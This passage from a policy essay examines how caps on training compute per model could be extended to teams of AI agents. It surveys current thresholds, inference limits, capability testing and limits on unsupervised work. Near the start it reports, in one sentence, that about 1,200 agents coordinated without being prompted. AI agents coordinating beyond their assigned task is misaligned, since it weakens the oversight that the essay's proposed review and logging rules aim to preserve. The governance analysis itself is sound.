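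Some of the evidence fits this view. A search agent brings back facts that its planner didn't have, and weaker members of AgentFugue's mixed teams did much better when they could read other models' notes. A network doesn't necessarily need a designer, since METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents from one developer had coordinated unprompted.

The opposing view is that a team can't plan or judge well if none of its members can. A specialist can supply a missing fact or skill, but some agent still has to decide what the job requires, notice when a plan is failing and tell a good result from one that only looks good. If no agent can do this, the planner's ability limits what the team can do, however many workers it has. In Cursor's project, even strong models failed when one of them had to run everything.

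A group can still plan better than its members usually do. Suppose a weak model writes a workable plan 2% of the time. In 150 independent attempts, the chance of at least one workable plan is about 95%. The team must then recognise that plan, which is easy when the task is a short program with good tests. A plan for a browser is much harder to judge, because a fault may only appear once a simple version exists, as happened with the architecture of Cursor's first browser. Weak reviewers can't easily solve this problem, because they make too many errors, often the same ones.

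The two sides disagree more about where judgement comes from than about teams of specialists. A network of models could do things that none of its members can do alone, if those things are combinations of skills its members already have. It is much less clear that many weak judges can together judge well when the task provides no way to test the result. None of the large projects so far has tried this, because they all used strong models, human guidance or both.

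## How a cap on training compute per model could cover teams

If many models that a compute cap permits could together do the work of one it forbids, the cap would restrict what people can do with AI less than intended. To cover teams, a government would have to count training compute differently or add a second rule, and every obvious option would also hinder some ordinary work.

### What current laws count

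Current laws set thresholds for training compute rather than caps. A developer that crosses one may still train and sell the model but takes on extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

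American rules have used a higher figure, 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than that, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a Californian bill with the same figure, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. A later Californian law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets transparency duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning of the same model toward that threshold.

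None of these thresholds adds up the training compute of all the models in a system. Heim and Koessler note that regulators have no agreed line between a model and a system. Heim and Koessler define the model as its weights (the numbers that training produces) and source code, and the system as everything beyond that, including calls to other models. By this definition a team is a system, and the law applies only to each of its members separately. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code do not address inference either.

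Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the introductory text that guides how courts read the law, is a partial exception. It counts the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a team of models wrote that data, their inference compute would count towards the new model's total. Heim and Koessler would rather count only the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so nobody could keep the figure up to date.

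### A proposal for an actual cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a MIRI fellowship, gives its three limits:

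| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Developer must declare it, get approval and accept oversight |
| Post-training (further training after the main run) | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, at which the EU only adds duties. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A thousand such chips would reach the cap in a little over five weeks, and ten would reach the monitoring limit in the same time.

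All three limits apply to training. A team made of permitted models would therefore be permitted, whatever it could do.

### Fifty copies and fifty models

The simplest way to apply the cap to a team is to add up its members' training compute, but the total depends on what counts as a separate model. If a developer trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and runs fifty copies of it, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, because the training happened only once. If fifty developers each train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and someone connects the models, the total is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

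In an intermediate case, fifty companies might each fine-tune the same model, adding 1% to the 10²⁴ operations used to train it. If the rule counts the shared training once, the total is 10²⁴ + 50 × 10²², or 1.5 × 10²⁴. If it counts every version in full, the total is about 5 × 10²⁵.

| Team | Largest member | Total training compute | Above a 10²⁵ limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty copies of one model | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | No |
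| Fifty fine-tuned versions, shared training counted once | 1.01 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Fifty fine-tuned versions, each counted in full | 1.01 × 10²⁴ | 5.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Fifty separately trained models | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The rule thus catches teams of different models but misses teams of copies, which voting usually relies on. This is backwards if the aim is to catch the teams that work best. Copies of one small model completed the million-step puzzle, while different models make so many of the same mistakes that nine of them were equivalent to about two independent voters. The fifty separate models in the last row have fifty times the total training compute of the fifty copies, but the evidence does not suggest that they would be nearly fifty times as capable, or necessarily more capable at all.

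Counting each running copy as a new model would extend the cap to teams in principle, but it would make little sense. Developers run so many copies of popular models that almost any successful chatbot would break the limit, even though its copies are answering unrelated questions from different people. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it.

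### Adding up the models in a system

A cap on the total training compute of a system's distinct models would still cover mixtures, routers and teams in which a large planner directs different, smaller models. To apply it, a regulator would need a list of every model the system can call and the training compute of each. The company that assembles the system often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the models, so their developers would have to supply those figures.

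The regulator would also have to decide which models count as part of the same system. An agent that reads a web page written by another company's agent has used that agent's output, but few people would call the two a team. A workable definition might require that one operator controls both models, or that both work on the same assigned task. To apply either definition, the regulator would still have to find out what the models are doing.

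Many harmless products combine models. A voice assistant may use one model to recognise speech, another to write the reply and a third to screen it for abuse. A website may let its users choose among ten chatbots. If a product's total training compute were capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be illegal to combine a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one trained with 2 × 10²⁴, even if the second only checked spelling. If safety filters counted towards the total, the rule would discourage developers from adding them. A regulator could exempt models below a certain size, but that would also exempt the large teams of small models that the rule was meant to address.

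A ban based on the sum is therefore a poor rule. Requiring companies to report the sum could be more useful, since regulators could then see which companies are assembling large collections of models.

### Limiting inference compute or the number of copies

A limit on the inference compute spent on one task would cover both teams of copies of one model and teams of different models. It would also cover a single agent that reasons for a very long time, which seems right if the concern is what a system can do rather than how many parts it has.

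The difficulty lies in the word "task". In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI (a research group that tracks the resources used in AI) gives the example of a company that doubles its output by running twice as many copies of a model, with no new training. The company might use the extra copies to serve twice as many customers without doing a harder job for any of them. A limit on its total inference compute would apply equally to serving more customers and to doing harder jobs.

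By a rough estimate, the total compute used would reveal little. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that the FLOP needed to generate one token is about the square root of the FLOP used to train the model. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 10¹² FLOP per token. If each of the 3.1 million calls in the million-step puzzle had used 1,000 tokens on such a model, the run would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3% of the training compute. A chatbot running on the same model would use as much in a day if it had 300,000 users and each used 10,000 tokens.

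To apply the cap to a team of models, a regulator would have to know which requests belong together. Cloud companies and model providers are the obvious sources of this information, and some researchers already want them to identify customers who buy large amounts of computation for training. Ansari notes that inference is harder to track because it arrives as a stream of small requests, often generated automatically by programs. Monitoring individual requests also directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run. If someone runs an openly published model on their own machines, no provider sees the requests.

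Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that major providers already sell or run the basic technology for fifteen of them. These ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven. They describe whether the technology exists, not whether it is good enough for a regulator. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate when a well-resourced state runs the models. The tools are therefore better suited to domestic rules for cooperative companies than to a treaty between rival states.

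Ord's deeper objection is that a limit on inference would make the same model legal in one person's hands and illegal in another's, depending on how long each ran it. A limit on training separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and a model's status doesn't change once it exists. Governments regulate how things are used in many fields, but this takes continuous supervision, whereas a training run happens once and in a known place. Pistillo and colleagues accept that inference compute would give a fuller picture of what a model can do, but doubt that regulators could use it in practice. Developers rarely publish the figures, new techniques keep making inference cheaper, and researchers know less about how ability relates to inference compute than to training compute.

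A low limit on computation would put many harmless uses at risk. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computation needed for several kinds of digital misuse with small models, such as automated disinformation, and compared it with ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and transcribing calls. Every ordinary workload he profiled needed more computation than the misuse, so a limit low enough to stop the misuse would also have stopped the research. Puri's cases aren't long tasks by teams, but they show that a low limit can block harmless work along with misuse.

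A fixed limit would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. At that rate, agent capacity would be 21 times as large after two years, and a limit that once affected only exceptional projects would affect routine ones.

A limit on the number of copies working on one task is easier to state. A limit of ten would have covered the teams behind the C compiler, the browser and the rewrite of Bun, but not AgentFugue's pairs of note-sharing agents. It would mostly control speed, since a single agent could have worked through the compiler project's sessions one after another. It could also restrict many routine uses of copies, such as checking ten thousand invoices or testing every page of a website.

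The scarcity of chips already limits teams to some extent. Developers can run fewer copies of a model at once if each copy needs more inference, as Ord and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, both point out. A team that uses a hundred times as much computation per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same machines. This keeps teams that use so much computation from spreading widely at first, but it doesn't stop someone from running one.

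### Setting the cap lower by a safety margin

A government could still cap training compute per model but set the cap lower. It would decide which level of performance it wants to prevent, then reduce the cap by the amount of training compute that extra inference can replace.

Villalobos and Atkinson published the estimates needed for this calculation. They studied techniques such as drawing many answers and keeping the best, searching through possible moves in a game, and reasoning step by step. Their exchange rates depend on the kind of task. The last column below applies each rate to the case of a government that wants no system to outperform what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do today.

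| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces | Cap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | 10²⁴ |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 10²³ |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10²¹ to 10²² |

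The middle row is the closest to the long tasks that teams attempt. In that row, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and run with 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap falls from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the rate in the last row only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check each attempt.

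MIRI's proposal has a gap of the same size between its monitoring limit of 10²² and its cap of 10²⁴. If the middle rate is right, any model that could match a forbidden one by using extra inference would at least have been declared and approved.

Lowering the cap by a margin covers every kind of team, because it limits every model that could be a member. As under any cap, the regulator monitors training runs and doesn't need to know who is running which models. But a lower cap means monitoring far more training runs. Ten thousand A100 chips would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred chips, which many universities and small companies could afford, would reach 10²³ in the same time.

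A cap low enough to cover teams of weak models would severely restrict harmless uses. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta reports training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²³ FLOP would have forbidden even that model, though a team of such models achieved almost nothing in ALEM.

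#### Whether the exchange rate holds for teams of weak models

Villalobos and Atkinson did not measure teams. Their search results came from a board game, and their figures for repeated attempts came from code and mathematics. No model in those experiments had to divide a job, pass on what it had learned or recover from another agent's mistake. When a task "divides into easier parts", an agent still has to divide it, and a weak planner may not manage that however much inference compute it uses. The estimates also describe models around the level of GPT-4, which already did reasonably well at many of the tasks.

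For a model below the competence floor, the exchange rate between extra attempts and training compute may be close to zero. Extra attempts don't make up for less training when the copies all make the same mistake or never write a workable plan.

The estimate can also err in the other direction. When people supply the procedure and the steps are easy to compare, as in the million-step puzzle, a little extra inference can achieve what perhaps no realistic increase in training could. A single margin would therefore be too wide for some tasks and too narrow for others.

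Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations of techniques to save at most about two to three orders of magnitude of training compute, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with one another. For instance, adding voting to a system that already generates many answers and picks the best may improve it little.

Ord takes a less comfortable view. He uses a similar rate as a rule of thumb:

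effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is nearly the level of a 10²⁷ model. Ord added that many methods stop improving well before inference is scaled up 10,000 times, but he expected developers to keep raising that limit.

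Ruiloba Portilla checked this worry against benchmark results from 2024 to 2026. In each half-year, scores rose with the number of inference tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Over time, models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off, though the gain per token showed no steady trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still worth having.

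Most of the curves connect different models rather than following one model as its budget grows, so a plateau may partly reflect which models happened to use the most tokens. The post also overstates how much extra inference compute was needed to make up for less training on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those figures differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders. A smaller model also needs fewer operations per token, so the difference in compute would be smaller still.

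The same post includes a better-controlled comparison that is more relevant to weak models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. When both reasoned for longer, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service conversations. The larger model generally benefited more on the harder tests. This suggests that for the hardest tasks, which a government would care about most, extra inference is the least effective substitute for training. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither worked in a team.

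Any margin also shrinks over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms double what developers get from a given amount of training compute about every eight months, with a range of 4.5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a hundredfold margin would disappear in about four and a half years unless the government kept lowering the cap.

### Testing the system that people use

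A regulator could test the team itself instead of guessing its abilities from its members' training. This would cover teams of copies and mixed teams equally, and a team that turned out to be useless would pass. Heim and Koessler agree that tests of ability are a better guide to risk than training compute. They would still check training compute first, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while a test needs a finished model.

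To test a team, a tester needs more than the model, because the harness, tools, prompts, number of copies and budget all affect the result. Fifteen models can form 4,943 different groups of one to five members, even without changing prompts or adding copies. A regulator could not test them all, so it would have to test the systems that companies sell or run on a large scale, plus a few strong designs built around each new model.

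The inference budget matters most in a test. A poor result proves little if users can spend a hundred times as much on a task as the tester did. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that evaluators spend more on inference than ordinary users would, to reveal abilities that will become available to those users as costs fall. Such tests are expensive, and they are already hard to do well for long tasks. METR, for example, has trouble with tasks longer than 16 hours.

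Puri adds that tests go out of date quickly, a system may do worse on an official test than in use, and governments would have to build an agency with the skill to keep up. Testing burdens harmless uses mostly because it has to be repeated. Even new role descriptions or a new order of work can change what a team achieves, as Cemri and colleagues found with ChatDev. A small company could hardly improve its product if every such change required a new test, but without any retesting the results would soon no longer apply to the system in use.

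*Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) proposes a broader assessment that scores a system from 0 to 10 on each of thirteen dimensions and combines the scores using fixed weights. Training compute counts for only 7% of the total. Four other dimensions are relevant to teams: autonomy, including the ability to create sub-agents (11%); inference compute (9%); unusual architectures such as swarms (7%); and scaffolding and tools (4%). A team with full marks on those four and zero on the rest would score 3.1 out of 10.

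This is one of the few proposals that explicitly account for agent teams, but its score is hard to interpret. Watson sets no threshold above which a system is too dangerous, and doesn't say whether good alignment with human values, another of the thirteen dimensions, should raise or lower the total. Because the total is a weighted sum, a low mark on one dimension can also offset a high mark on another. A regulator considering a ban would want to know whether a system can do a specific dangerous thing, which the total doesn't show.

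### Restricting long work without supervision

A government could also limit how long an AI system may work before a person reviews it, regardless of how the models were made. This limit would cover copies, mixed teams and single strong agents. It fits the worry about long tasks better than the other rules do because it wouldn't affect short exchanges, which make up most ordinary use.

The limit has to count the work of all the agents together. If it allowed 24 hours between reviews, a team of 64 could do 64 days of agent work in that time, and a team of 2,000 could do more than five years of it. Even a count of agent-hours measures effort, while METR's horizons measure difficulty.

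Reviews also have to be thorough. If reviewing one agent's work took a minute, checking 2,000 agents every hour would take more than 33 people. Sumner's close supervision of the Bun project would probably satisfy any sensible rule, while Cursor's week-long run without human help would break most of them. Watson suggests narrower rules that would require an agent to get a person's agreement before creating sub-agents and to pause regularly to reassess any plan that might have severe consequences.

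A regulator would need logs of when each run began, which agents it started and when a person approved the next stage. Companies that host agents could keep these logs without knowing how much compute went into training. Ansari also finds that controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning that removes the safeguards inside it. The regulator could get logs from private machines only through inspection, and a logged approval wouldn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

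The rule would hinder ordinary uses such as overnight software tests, server monitoring and long searches through scientific papers. Requiring consent for every sub-agent would be especially awkward when the planner creates workers as it goes. The rule could instead let a person approve a set of workers in advance, within a stated budget, or it could apply only where agents can spend money, change important systems or act on the open internet. Either change would make the rule less disruptive but give the regulator more cases to judge.

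### A first filter or a final limit

Heim and Koessler describe training compute as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It suits this role because it is easy to measure, developers know it early, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help verify it. Like most researchers who defend compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler don't defend them as bans. They argue that compute alone is too crude to determine which restrictions a model needs, though they accept precautionary measures that a regulator can lift later. Pistillo and colleagues take nearly the same position and want a threshold that triggers scrutiny and comes with a way to update it.

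Puri doubts that even this is enough. He found that the model size needed for a given score on one public leaderboard fell about tenfold in a year, and he lists agentic workflows among the reasons small models can now do what only large ones could before. All the models he considers would fall below the EU's threshold, so a filter based on it would never select them for further tests. However, his evidence on ability comes mainly from benchmark scores, and he acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to those benchmarks. The evidence supports concern about misuse that requires many short outputs, such as fraud or propaganda, much better than concern about teams that carry out long plans.

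A government unsure how capable teams are could put a wide safety margin on the reporting threshold and set the ban at a higher level. A reporting threshold of 10²³ would inconvenience many harmless developers, who would have to fill in a form, but a ban at that level would take away the small models that researchers and companies use every day. MIRI's two limits are arranged this way, although both are very low.

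Ord suggests another way to divide the levels, in which the rule would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP and also smaller ones, perhaps from 10²⁴, that have been further trained to make good use of large amounts of inference. The proposal is meant for single models that reason at length, but the same training probably also helps a model plan and work with others, so the rule would cover the better team members too. Ord concedes that this division makes the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

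A cap on individual models covers some teams without any extra rules. A cap that kept frontier models from existing would also have prevented the teams behind the compiler, the browser and Bun. Extra rules matter for teams whose members would all be legal under the cap, and how much they matter depends on how capable a single member can be under the cap.
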